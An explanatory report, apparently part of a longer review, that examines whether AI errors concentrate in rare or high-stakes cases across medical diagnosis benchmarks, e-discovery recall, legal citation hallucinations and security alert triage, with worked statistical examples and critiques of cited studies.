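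The systems often made the same mistakes. All seven missed the same hidden second fracture on one hip X-ray. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. In one of these, six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. A patient who asked a second chatbot would probably have taken its agreement as confirmation. However, some of the wrong options were answers that systems had given in free-form replies, which made it more likely that several would choose them.

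Many of the ClinEdge errors involved doing too much, whereas NOHARM's severe errors mostly involved leaving something out. A NOHARM plan can contain many actions, so a system has many chances to forget one. In ClinEdge, a system usually has to commit to one treatment, and when it was wrong it tended to choose the more aggressive one. Some of those errors also began with an omission, since a system that overlooks a fracture will plan for the wrong injury.

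Giving several models the same evidence can make their failures more alike. Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same report on each question, compiled from Radiopaedia. Average accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent, but the most popular answer was wrong on 20 of the 169 questions, up from 16 without the report. In the worst cases, the share of models with the right answer fell by 79 percentage points after they read the report.

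Voting does not solve this problem. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models and took the majority answer in each. The groups did better than the average model but, overall, no better than their best member. When the group of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 was given retrieved passages, its majority answer was wrong on 13 percent of questions, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 9 percent of all questions.

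A second model helped more in NOHARM. When a model revised a plan written by a different model, the result scored 2.6 points higher on average than when it revised its own. The gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. The task may explain the contrast with voting. A reviewer can repair an omission by adding one missing action, even if it would have omitted others itself. In a vote on a single diagnosis, a model with the right answer is outvoted if the other two make the same mistake.

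### Why unusual cases need ordinary ones for comparison

The systems in ClinEdge failed 79 percent of the time. ClinEdge contains no ordinary cases for comparison, so this result does not show whether AI errors concentrate in unusual ones.

Suppose that one patient in 100 is as unusual as those in ClinEdge, and that a system fails 79 percent of unusual cases and 2 percent of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 patients, it would make 79 errors on the 100 unusual cases and 198 on the 9,900 ordinary ones. The error rate would be about 40 times as high for unusual patients, but more than two-thirds of the errors would affect ordinary ones. If the system failed 20 percent of ordinary cases instead, its ClinEdge result would be the same, but unusual patients would account for only 4 percent of the errors.

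Sharma and colleagues included a case only if they expected a model that relies on familiar patterns to fail it, so the high failure rate is partly a result of the selection. They say it should not be read as an everyday error rate. They have not yet tested physicians on the same cases, so physicians may fail some of them too.

Unusual cases are also not always high-stakes. One of the 32 involved a harmless condition with alarming symptoms, and six of the seven systems recommended investigating it as a serious disease. That would cost the patient money and cause worry, but it would do much less harm than missing a hip fracture.

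The verdicts on individual cases are less stable than the count of 11 shared failures suggests. Six of the patients appear twice, once with multiple-choice options and once with a free answer. Across the seven systems, that gives 42 comparisons, and in 16 of them the system passed in one format and failed in the other. The only case that all seven systems passed was a free-answer question about a patient with spinal wear in the neck, and six of them failed the multiple-choice version.

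Researchers could test whether errors concentrate in unusual cases by taking ordinary and unusual patients from the same clinics and grading models' answers about both by the same rules. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with 2,000 real patients, comparing how often models ranked the right diagnosis first for common and rare diseases. They did not measure how much harm the wrong diagnoses would have done.

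## Relevant documents missed in litigation

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side must search its own files for documents relevant to the dispute and give them to the other side. A large company may have millions of emails and other files, too many for people to read, so lawyers use software to pick out the ones likely to be relevant. This method, called technology-assisted review, often finds about 80 percent of the relevant documents. Most relevant documents have little effect on a case but a few can decide it, so how much the missing 20 percent matters depends on which documents they are.

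Buchanan, Forrest and Webber's *FOMO and eDiscovery* gives an example from the litigation over Vioxx, a painkiller with heart risks. Its maker, Merck, argued at trial that it had cooperated with the American drug regulator to warn about those risks. But in an email exchange about the regulator's proposed warning label, two of Merck's top executives called the label "ugly cubed" and wrote that the company would not accept it. Lawyers used the exchange in at least a dozen trials, and it came up in congressional hearings that led to new powers for the regulator.

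### How the software chooses

The standard method before language models was continuous active learning. Grossman and Cormack, who own the trademark on the name, describe it in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). A lawyer gives the software one or more relevant documents, and it scores all the others by how likely they are to be relevant, based on the words they contain. People read some of the top-scoring documents and label each one relevant or not. The software learns from those labels, rescores the remaining documents, and offers a new batch. The review stops when few of the top-scoring documents are relevant and those few are neither new nor important. People then read only a sample of the remaining documents to check the result.

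Recall is the legal term for sensitivity. If a collection contains 10,000 relevant documents and the review finds 8,000 of them, recall is 80 percent. Aggregate accuracy is useless here because relevant documents are rare. When 1 percent of a collection is relevant, a review that marks every document irrelevant is 99 percent accurate.

The people who read the documents also make mistakes. If the software passes on 85 percent of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 85 percent of those, overall recall is 72 percent. Nobody knows the true number of relevant documents, so lawyers estimate recall by having an expert label a random sample. This estimate is also uncertain, because two competent teams typically agree on no more than about 70 percent of the documents that either team labels relevant. Some of the missed 20 percent may therefore be borderline documents that another expert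 would have called irrelevant.

Recall counts every relevant document equally, so the Merck emails would have weighed no more than a routine meeting invitation.

### Facts that appear more than once

Roitblat (2019), in *FOMO and eDiscovery*, argued that the missed documents rarely matter. (FOMO stands for "fear of missing out".) Roitblat worked at Mimecast, an email security and archiving company. His main point was that lawyers need facts, not documents, and the same fact often appears in several documents. If recall is 80 percent and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing all $k$ documents that contain a fact is

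$$0.2^k.$$

If a review has a 20 percent chance of missing each relevant document, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing a fact entirely is 20 percent when it appears in one document, 4 percent when it appears in two, and $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, when it appears in three.

Lawyers don't know how many documents contain a fact they have never seen, so Roitblat's own calculation took another route. Suppose a review finds 10,000 relevant documents and misses 2,500, and a certain fact appears in none of the 10,000. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the fact probably appears in no more than about 3 of every 10,000 relevant documents. A fact exactly that common would have a 5 percent chance of being absent from the documents found, and a chance of

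$$1 - 0.05^{2{,}500/10{,}000} = 52.7\%$$

of appearing at least once among those missed. Multiplying the two gives 2.6 percent. Roitblat concluded that only about 1 case in 38 would have any new fact among its missed documents.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation covers only one fact of one frequency. Buchanan and colleagues point out that a case has many facts. If 100 facts each have a 2.6 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one is 93 percent. Some rarer facts are also more likely to be lost. A fact that appears in 1 of every 10,000 relevant documents has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the found set and a 22 percent chance of appearing in the missed set, so its chance of being lost is 8 percent. (Buchanan and colleagues give 14 percent, but they multiplied by the 63 percent chance that the fact is present in the found set.) At 80 percent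 recall, the chance of losing any single fact is at most about 8 percent.

Roitblat also modeled a case with 300 facts that matter, a few common and most rare. He estimated that a review would need to find between 2,394 and 17,097 relevant documents to cover all 300, and many real reviews could find that many. Buchanan and colleagues recalculated the lower figure as 6,959.

### The receiving party's reply

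Buchanan is a trial lawyer at Seeger Weiss, and he and his co-authors wrote from the viewpoint of the party that receives documents. Forrest ran e-discovery analytics at ILS, and Webber was an independent statistician. A receiving party wants the search to be as complete as possible, and the other side usually pays for it.

They objected most to the assumption that misses are random. The software looks for documents that resemble the relevant ones it has already seen. If a fact appears only in oddly worded documents, the software may miss all of them for the same reason. Roitblat had acknowledged that his calculations assumed random selection, but he expected only a small effect if that assumption was wrong.

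Suppose the software finds 95 percent of documents with familiar wording but only 20 percent of those with unusual wording. If 80 percent of facts appear in the first group and 20 percent in the second, and each fact appears in the same number of documents, overall recall is still 80 percent.

| Documents containing the fact | Chance of missing them all, if misses are independent | Chance of missing them all in this example |
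|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 7% |

Repetition still helps, but far less than it would if misses were independent. Nearly all the lost facts are unusually worded, and a fact of that kind that appears in three documents has a 51 percent chance of being lost.

Buchanan and colleagues ran their own simulation with Roitblat's 300 facts, but made each fact more likely to turn up again every time the software found a document containing it. With random selection, about 10,500 relevant documents were typically enough to cover every fact. With this bias, the same number of documents typically left out 70 of the 300.

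The strength of the bias in the simulation is arbitrary and very high. By the end, the software's past finds influence what it finds next about 20 times as much as the true frequencies of the facts do. The simulation also never runs out of documents about common facts, whereas in a real review the software would eventually exhaust these and move on to less familiar ones. The simulation therefore shows that bias can hide facts, but not how many it hides in practice.

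Their other objection is that the same words can mean different things in different documents. A sentence about a product's risks may be unremarkable in a file written years before a recall but damning in one written just after it. The recipient matters too. A company's defence may depend on whether its chief executive knew of a danger, so twenty copies of a warning sent to junior engineers cannot replace the one that reached the chief executive. For a fact like that, $k$ is 1 and the chance of missing it is 20 percent even if misses are random.

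Buchanan and colleagues say that software that classifies text would undoubtedly give the Merck emails a low score, but they did not test this. They also report that extra searches, for example by keyword, date or key person, almost always find something useful among low-scoring documents. They give no counts, and a document can be useful to a lawyer without being decisive.

### Roitblat's experiment with topics

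Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, then tested his argument on real text, including a version of the test in which the software did not select documents at random. The relevant documents were 1,676 short social media posts that researchers had labelled as microaggressions, remarks that express prejudice against a minority. Another 2,000 posts served as the irrelevant documents.

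He first ran a program that finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Such a program might put "court" with "judge" in one topic and with "tennis" in another. He set the number of topics at 100 and assigned each relevant post to the topic it matched best. The classifiers that later searched for relevant posts had no access to these topics.

The first classifier, naive Bayes, learned which words were more common in relevant posts than in irrelevant ones. Roitblat trained it on a random selection that included 1,257 of the 1,676 relevant posts. The second, a support vector machine, learned the boundary that best separated the two kinds of post. He trained it by simulated continuous active learning, in batches of the 100 posts it rated most likely to be relevant, until it reached about the same recall as the first. He then compared the topics of the posts each classifier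 found with the topics of those it missed.

| | Naive Bayes, random training | Support vector machine, continuous active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Relevant posts missed | 318 | 314 |
| Topics among the posts found | 100 | 100 |
| Topics among the posts missed | 93 | 92 |
| Topics only among the posts missed | 0 | 0 |

Neither classifier missed any topic entirely. The missed posts came from almost every topic, which suggests that they were not heavily concentrated in a few. This is some evidence against a bias as strong as the one in Buchanan and colleagues' simulation.

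But the experiment was very unlikely to show a topic being missed entirely unless misses clustered strongly. The rarest topic had four posts, or 0.24 percent of the relevant posts. If each post had an independent 19 percent chance of being missed, the chance of missing all four would be about 0.1 percent, and most topics were much larger. The experiment did not test the case that worries a receiving party most, a topic that appears in only one post.

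The topics were also much broader than individual facts. One topic's most typical words included "student", "female", "street" and "deserve". In a product liability case, a memo that proposes a safety warning and a memo that orders staff to suppress it could easily share a topic, and finding the first would not make up for missing the second.

*FOMO* (Roitblat, 2020) reports a second test, on almost 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 categories. The rarest category appeared on about 17 pages, or about 1 in 700,000. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and in 95 percent of the shuffles, the first 18.4 percent of the pages included every category. This confirms that random selection finds repeated categories quickly, but it does not show whether a classifier's misses are random, because no classifier chose the pages.

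In the same paper, Roitblat answers lawyers who worry that a review might find a weak example of a topic and miss a stronger one. He argues that the stronger example can count as a separate topic, and that there is no reason strong evidence should be systematically harder to find. He also acknowledges that his analysis does not cover how much a document proves. Whether strong evidence is harder to find is an empirical question, and neither of his experiments measured it. People who are hiding something may avoid the obvious words, but they may also write bluntly in messages they expect to stay private.

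Roitblat also cites a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers searched by keyword for documents about a train accident. The lawyers stopped when they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20 percent. He takes their satisfaction as a sign that low recall may be enough. Their satisfaction is weak evidence for this, because they didn't know what they had missed.

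According to *QuOTeS* (2023), Cormack and Grossman found in another experiment that continuous active learning reached high recall on each facet of a topic as well as on the topic overall. This makes it less likely that the method will miss a whole category of documents. But a facet normally contains many documents, so this result also doesn't show whether the method finds a single decisive one.

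### The producing party's evidence

In *FOMO and eDiscovery*, Keeling and Buschbacher supported Roitblat from the viewpoint of the producing party, which hands over the documents. Both were lawyers at Sidley Austin, which represents plaintiffs as well as defendants. A producing party has an interest in a narrower search because it costs less and exposes fewer of its files. Keeling and Buschbacher cite an estimate of $18,000 per gigabyte for collecting, processing and reviewing data. The federal rules require only a reasonable search in proportion to the needs of the case, and the two lawyers suggest that a receiving party that wants more should pay for it.

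Their evidence came from one of their own cases, which lasted nearly two years and ended in a long trial. They had set the software to aim for 75 percent recall, and it excluded more than 7 million documents from human review. Reviewers then read two samples of the excluded documents, 4,750 in all, and found 228 relevant ones. None of the 228 became evidence at trial. Of the roughly 5 million documents their side produced, fewer than 50 became trial exhibits, and every document used at trial had scored above the software's cut-off.

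The 228 documents show that 4.8 percent of the discarded documents were relevant. Applied to the 7 million discarded documents, that rate implies about 336,000 relevant documents that nobody read. Keeling and Buschbacher mistakenly treat the 4.8 percent as the share of relevant documents that the review failed to produce.

The sample was also far too small to tell whether any of the missed documents were important. At most 1 in 100,000 of the documents produced became an exhibit. If the missed documents had been just as valuable, the chance of finding an exhibit among 228 of them would have been about 0.2 percent, but the full 336,000 would have contained about three. Every exhibit had scored above the cut-off, which is unsurprising because lawyers cannot use documents they don't know about, and almost nobody had seen the ones below it.

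The case supports the broader point that most relevant documents are of little use. If only 50 documents in 5 million matter, a review could miss a million of the others without affecting the trial. It could also find 99.99 percent of the relevant documents and still miss the one that would have decided the case.

### Language models and decisive documents

Some newer tools use a language model to classify each document as relevant or not, based on a lawyer's written instructions. In 2026, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared one such tool, Relativity's aiR, with an older active-learning system and a team of 24 reviewers. Both reviews covered 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*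 (2026). The working hours below come from Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*.

| | Language model | Older software and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Share of selected documents that were relevant | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Human reviewers caused most of the older method's misses. The software picked out 97.2 percent of the relevant documents, about 71 of the 73, but the reviewers then rejected about 24 of those. When Cormack and Grossman applied the reviewers' decisions to the language model's selections too, its recall fell to 59.5 percent. They concluded that the two methods were comparable and that a method of their own did about as well at lower cost.

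The review team's own quality check missed the problem. According to Cameron, it sampled the documents set aside in the standard way and estimated recall at 100 percent. It could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The expert's labels were not perfect either. After seeing the language model's reasoning, the expert changed 10 labels from irrelevant to relevant, although Cameron notes that the model may have been persuasive rather than right.

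The published results do not show whether the language model's 9 misses or the review team's 26 included anything important. The language model had a category for "highly responsive" documents, but neither Cormack and Grossman nor Cameron gives a separate recall figure for documents the expert considered decisive. Studies of any kind of document review seldom report such figures. Without them, nobody can say whether software misses decisive documents more or less often than ordinary ones.

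The random sample was too small to answer the question anyway. Suppose 4 of the 73 relevant documents were decisive and the language model found all 4. Its true miss rate on decisive documents could still be as high as 53 percent. To show that the rate is below 5 percent, the model would have to find all of 59 decisive documents. If 1 relevant document in 100 is decisive, a random sample would need about 80,000 documents to include 59 decisive ones, which is more than the whole collection.

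In *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery*, Oehrle notes that sampling may miss "hot" documents because they are so rare, and suggests that people search for them separately in a chosen part of the collection. Grossman and Cormack recommend extra keyword searches among the discarded documents for the same reason. They consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves out unusual but important documents, regardless of its recall.

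Researchers could measure recall on decisive documents with old trial exhibits. Buchanan and colleagues found the Merck emails in a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco, where many documents still carry their exhibit numbers. The opioid documents in the Redgrave study also came from that university's archives. A tester could mix known exhibits with ordinary relevant documents from the same case and compare how many of each the software finds. Exhibits are an imperfect sample because they include only documents somebody found, but many date from before this kind of software was in use.

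Courts could also ask how much the missed documents matter, which recall does not measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a guide by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2023 order in a case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens that included a worksheet for estimating how many relevant documents a review had missed and how much they mattered. But the guide's own five core measures treat all relevant documents as equally important. Three of its five authors work for Relativity.

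A receiving party may not be able to see even the ordinary error rates. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 case in California, the plaintiffs asked for error rates and estimates of what LinkedIn's language-model review had missed. The court refused because the plaintiffs had no evidence of a specific flaw in the process, according to Berger's *AI-Assisted Disclosure*. Such evidence is hard to get for a party that sees only the documents the other side chose to produce.

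## Invented and misstated case law

In the United States, court decisions are part of the law, so lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases in which a court ruled the same way. Language models sometimes invent such cases, or cite real ones but misstate what the court decided. Researchers call both mistakes hallucinations.

Courts cite one another's decisions, so researchers can measure a case's prominence separately from its stakes. Legal research is therefore a good area for distinguishing the effect of rarity on errors from the effect of stakes.

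### What the models of 2023 knew about federal cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 questions to four models that are now outdated: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the district (trial) courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They spread the sample evenly over the years and, for the lower courts, over regions.

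The questions fell into 14 tasks. The simplest asked whether a case existed, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation or asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. The most complex included stating a case's central holding, meaning the legal principle it stands for.

Dahl and colleagues could check the answers to nine tasks against legal databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's wording, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. They treat the share of contradictions as a minimum error rate, but only one answer in each contradictory pair has to be wrong, so the minimum error rate per answer is half that share. The method also misses any mistake that a model makes in both answers.

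GPT-4 was wrong 58 percent of the time on the tasks with known answers, and Llama 2 was wrong 88 percent of the time. The models generally made more errors on more complex tasks. All four models did little or no better than random guessing when asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed with each other. The table shows GPT-4's results on six tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
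|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court: wrong | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Give the citation: wrong | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Name the opinion's author: wrong | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| State the facts: answers contradict | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| State the legal question: answers contradict | 57% | 81% | 76% |
| State the central holding: answers contradict | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Dahl and colleagues conclude that errors increase at each step down the court hierarchy. The evidence is good for the step from the Supreme Court to the courts of appeals, but in this table GPT-4 does worse on district courts than on courts of appeals only when it has to name the court. That task is harder at lower levels because a citation reveals the level of the court, leaving one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts.

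Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and the Second Circuit, which includes New York. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country, but they did worst on the D.C. Circuit in Washington, which lawyers often consider the most influential.

### Prominence and consequences

To measure prominence directly, Dahl and colleagues used PageRank, a method that Google developed to rank web pages. A case scores highly if many cases cite it, and a citation counts for more when it comes from a case that itself scores highly. In the standard form, the score of case $i$ is

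$$r_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j\ \text{cites}\ i}\frac{r_j}{c_j},$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $c_j$ is the number of cases that case $j$ cites, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. Dividing by $c_j$ means that a case with a hundred citations passes on less to each than a case with five.

The models made fewer mistakes about more prominent Supreme Court cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, errors fell sharply above about the 90th percentile of prominence, but Llama 2 showed no such drop. The models did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest. The prominence comparison covered only the Supreme Court, whose least-cited rulings are still better known than most trial court decisions.

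These results support the claim that errors concentrate in rare cases, but they do not settle whether errors concentrate in high-stakes ones, because Dahl and colleagues did not measure the consequences of relying on an answer. A little-cited trial court ruling may be the only decision on facts like a particular client's. It does not bind other courts, but it may persuade a judge, and a lawyer who gets it wrong could lose the case. The same ruling is irrelevant to most other clients. A mistake about a famous Supreme Court precedent could affect many more people, although a judge or opposing lawyer is more likely to notice it.

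Dahl and colleagues also gave obscure and famous cases an equal chance of selection. Lawyers cite famous cases far more often, so most of the wrong answers they received could still have been about well-known cases.

When the question wrongly implied that a Supreme Court case had been overruled, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53 percent of the time. A lawyer who believed the answer might abandon a valid precedent. Dahl and colleagues argue that the risks are greatest for people without a lawyer, who often appear in lower courts and may not recognise a mistaken premise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that lay wording may cause more errors, but it does not test this.

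### Tools that look up the law

The models in that study answered from memory. Commercial research tools retrieve documents from a legal database and base their answers on them. This should help most with obscure law. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three such tools on 202 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading information in more than one answer in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in a third. Hallucinations were only slightly more common on questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law than on general ones.

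Many of the mistakes concerned cases the tools had access to. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. It also described a Nebraska court as having reversed a Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61 percent of the tool's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20 percent. Retrieval can make an obscure case available, but the model may still misread it.

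*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models with access to web and case-law search. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must include. An answer passed only if it included every point and its citations passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 percent of questions with the search tools and 8.7 percent without them. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 48 percent in July 2026 to 55 percent by October.

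| Kind of question | Fully correct, average of 13 models |
|---|---|
| All questions | 27.2% |
| Health law | 44.2% |
| Administrative and regulatory law | 32.2% |
| Family law | 14.9% |
| Requires reconciling several or conflicting authorities | 20.4% |
| Does not require reconciling authorities | 29.9% |
| Six or fewer required points | 41.8% |
| Thirteen or more required points | 15.2% |

Conflicting authorities made questions harder even after Drozdov and colleagues accounted for the number of required points and sources. Models also tended to fail the same questions, so the difficulty comes partly from the questions themselves.

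Models did worst on family law, where cases can decide where a child lives, but better on criminal and immigration law, where a client may face prison or deportation. Family law also differs from state to state, so the relevant law may be harder to find. An area of law is a poor measure of stakes because it includes both routine filings and life-changing disputes.

The benchmark grades how central each missing point is. On 29.5 percent of questions, models missed at least one of the most important points, which include the main legal conclusion. These cases made up about 41 percent of all failures. Averaging partial credit would make the answers look much better, because every model earned between 68 and 86 percent of the available points.

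Other recent tests also found that error rates varied by place or subject. *Place Matters* (2025) found that hallucination rates differed significantly between answers about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9 percent of references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8 percent of references to statutes. Criminal procedure had the fewest references of any subject and the highest error rate, 41.4 percent. Both rarity and stakes may be high in this field, but a larger share of precedents among its references could also explain the result.

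*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) shows that an overall score can also hide which kind of error a tool tends to make. The study asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states had certain unemployment insurance rules. Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the rules that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the existing rules. A worker might miss out on a benefit if a tool overlooks a real rule, or waste time on a hopeless claim if it reports a rule that doesn't exist.

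Government attorneys had spent more than six months compiling the answer key, but they had missed some rules too. A research tool called STARA scored 83 percent against the original key and 92 percent after Afane and colleagues corrected the key, so about half of STARA's apparent errors came from the attorneys' omissions. Afane and colleagues did not make the same correction for the two commercial tools.

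### When the right case is missing

Most tests include the correct answer among the options, but a lawyer's search may not find the right case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five holdings belongs to the case the passage cites. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

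Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six language models, got 88.2 percent of the original questions right. When the right holding was missing, it still chose a wrong one 37.8 percent of the time. The other five did so more often, up to 85.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Jev, a system that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in 30.1 percent of these items. It was also more cautious when the right holding was present, rejecting all the options in 26.2 percent of those items.

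Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share invented or mismatched was about 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates are far below those Dahl and colleagues found, partly because the models chose which cases to cite and could avoid unfamiliar ones, and partly because the study did not count real cases cited for the wrong proposition.

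GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 citations from other cases. The median was as low as 105 for GPT-4o, which still invented far fewer cases. An improved model can therefore cite lesser-known cases while inventing fewer.

### Who appears in the court record

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that describe false citations. It listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year, according to Demir. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites an earlier count, from April, of 1,345 incidents. Of these, 803 (about 60 percent) involved people representing themselves, 509 involved attorneys, and 16 involved judges.

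Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Ninety percent of the law firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 percent of the cases and defendants in 31 percent. Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. Half of those involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's tools.

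These figures count only the people who were caught, so they don't measure who is most likely to make a mistake. Small firms dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm erred equally often. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. People without lawyers may use it more, and they usually lack the paid databases that make citations easy to check.

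False citations can harm clients as well as lawyers. Pfefferkorn notes that some of the filings came from lawyers whose clients faced criminal charges or the loss of parental rights. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Delaware, a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Penalties are a poor measure of stakes because they also depend on how the lawyer behaved. The New York lawyer, for example, had given opponents "the runaround" when they tried to collect the money.

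### The errors that courts don't notice

An error enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court discusses it in a decision. Charlotin warns, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database does not cover the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations.

Invented cases are the easiest to notice, because a search for the citation finds nothing or a different case. A misstated case passes that check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a source can be real and still not support the claim attached to it. Someone has to read the opinion and distinguish the court's holding from other material, such as a losing party's argument. Westlaw's 2024 tool sometimes made this harder by repeating a rule from an overruled case without citing it.

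Even so, 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. If each matter contained only one kind of error, and courts were five times as likely to notice the errors in the other 1,270 matters, misstated authorities would make up 42 percent of the recorded matters but about 79 percent of all matters with errors. The factor of five is hypothetical, but any difference in that direction makes misstatements look rarer than they are.

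Software may narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. All but one of the models they tested with their own search system found more than 80 percent of the invented and mismatched cases. Weaker models found only about half of the altered quotations and misstated holdings, but GPT-5 found 95 percent of the quotations and 83 percent of the holdings. It also raised many false alarms, since only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error.

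Real cases are harder to verify when they are obscure. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free legal database, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. A person who correctly cites a little-known ruling could therefore face suspicion.

Detection also changes how much harm an error does. A judge who discovers that a case is invented can disregard it, although the client may still suffer from the sanctions. A misstatement that nobody notices can influence the ruling, so the database probably omits many errors that changed an outcome. Opposing lawyers often find false citations, but that protection weakens if they rely on AI too. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI.

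## Security alerts and AI-written code

Many organisations run software that raises an alert when activity on their computers looks suspicious, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. A team known as a security operations centre then decides which alerts to investigate, a step called triage. An analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. Nobody may ever look at a closed alert again, so closing one that came from a real attack can leave an intruder free to steal data. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of the data breach at the American retailer Target, where the security team did not act on the alerts.

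AI systems now make some of these decisions, and they also write some of the software that attackers look for flaws in.

### Accuracy when attacks are rare

Accuracy is as uninformative for security alerts as it is for document review. If 100 of 100,000 alerts come from real incidents, software that closes every alert is 99.9 percent accurate but misses all 100 incidents. Yang and colleagues studied 115.6 million network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and linked only about 0.01 percent of them to successful attacks. To judge an advertised accuracy figure, a buyer needs to know how many of the alerts came from real incidents and how many of those the software caught.

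A useful system can have much lower accuracy. If it caught 97 of the 100 incidents and closed 73 percent of the other alerts, it would be 73 percent accurate. It would also escalate about 27,000 harmless alerts, so only about one in 280 escalated alerts would be a real incident.

Results also depend on what researchers count as an attack. At the Illinois centre, 49 percent of alerts were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. Security staff interviewed for Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* also attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. At least 27 percent of the Illinois alerts came from attacks that failed. If a test labels failed attacks as real, closing an alert about one counts as a miss even though little harm follows. Triage cannot help with an attack that sets off no alert, and network alerts could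 not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre in those years.

A single attack can also set off many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder got into one of the centre's servers through a misconfigured database and used it to attack other computers. This set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. A system that closed all but one of these alerts would have missed nearly all of them, but an analyst could still have discovered the attack from the one left open. A quieter intruder might set off only one or two alerts. If a system misses 40 percent of attack alerts, and misses are independent, it will miss every alert from a two-alert attack 16 percent of the time and every alert from a ten-alert attack about 0.01 percent of the time. Miss rates counted per alert therefore mostly reflect attacks that set off many alerts.

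### What tests of automated triage report

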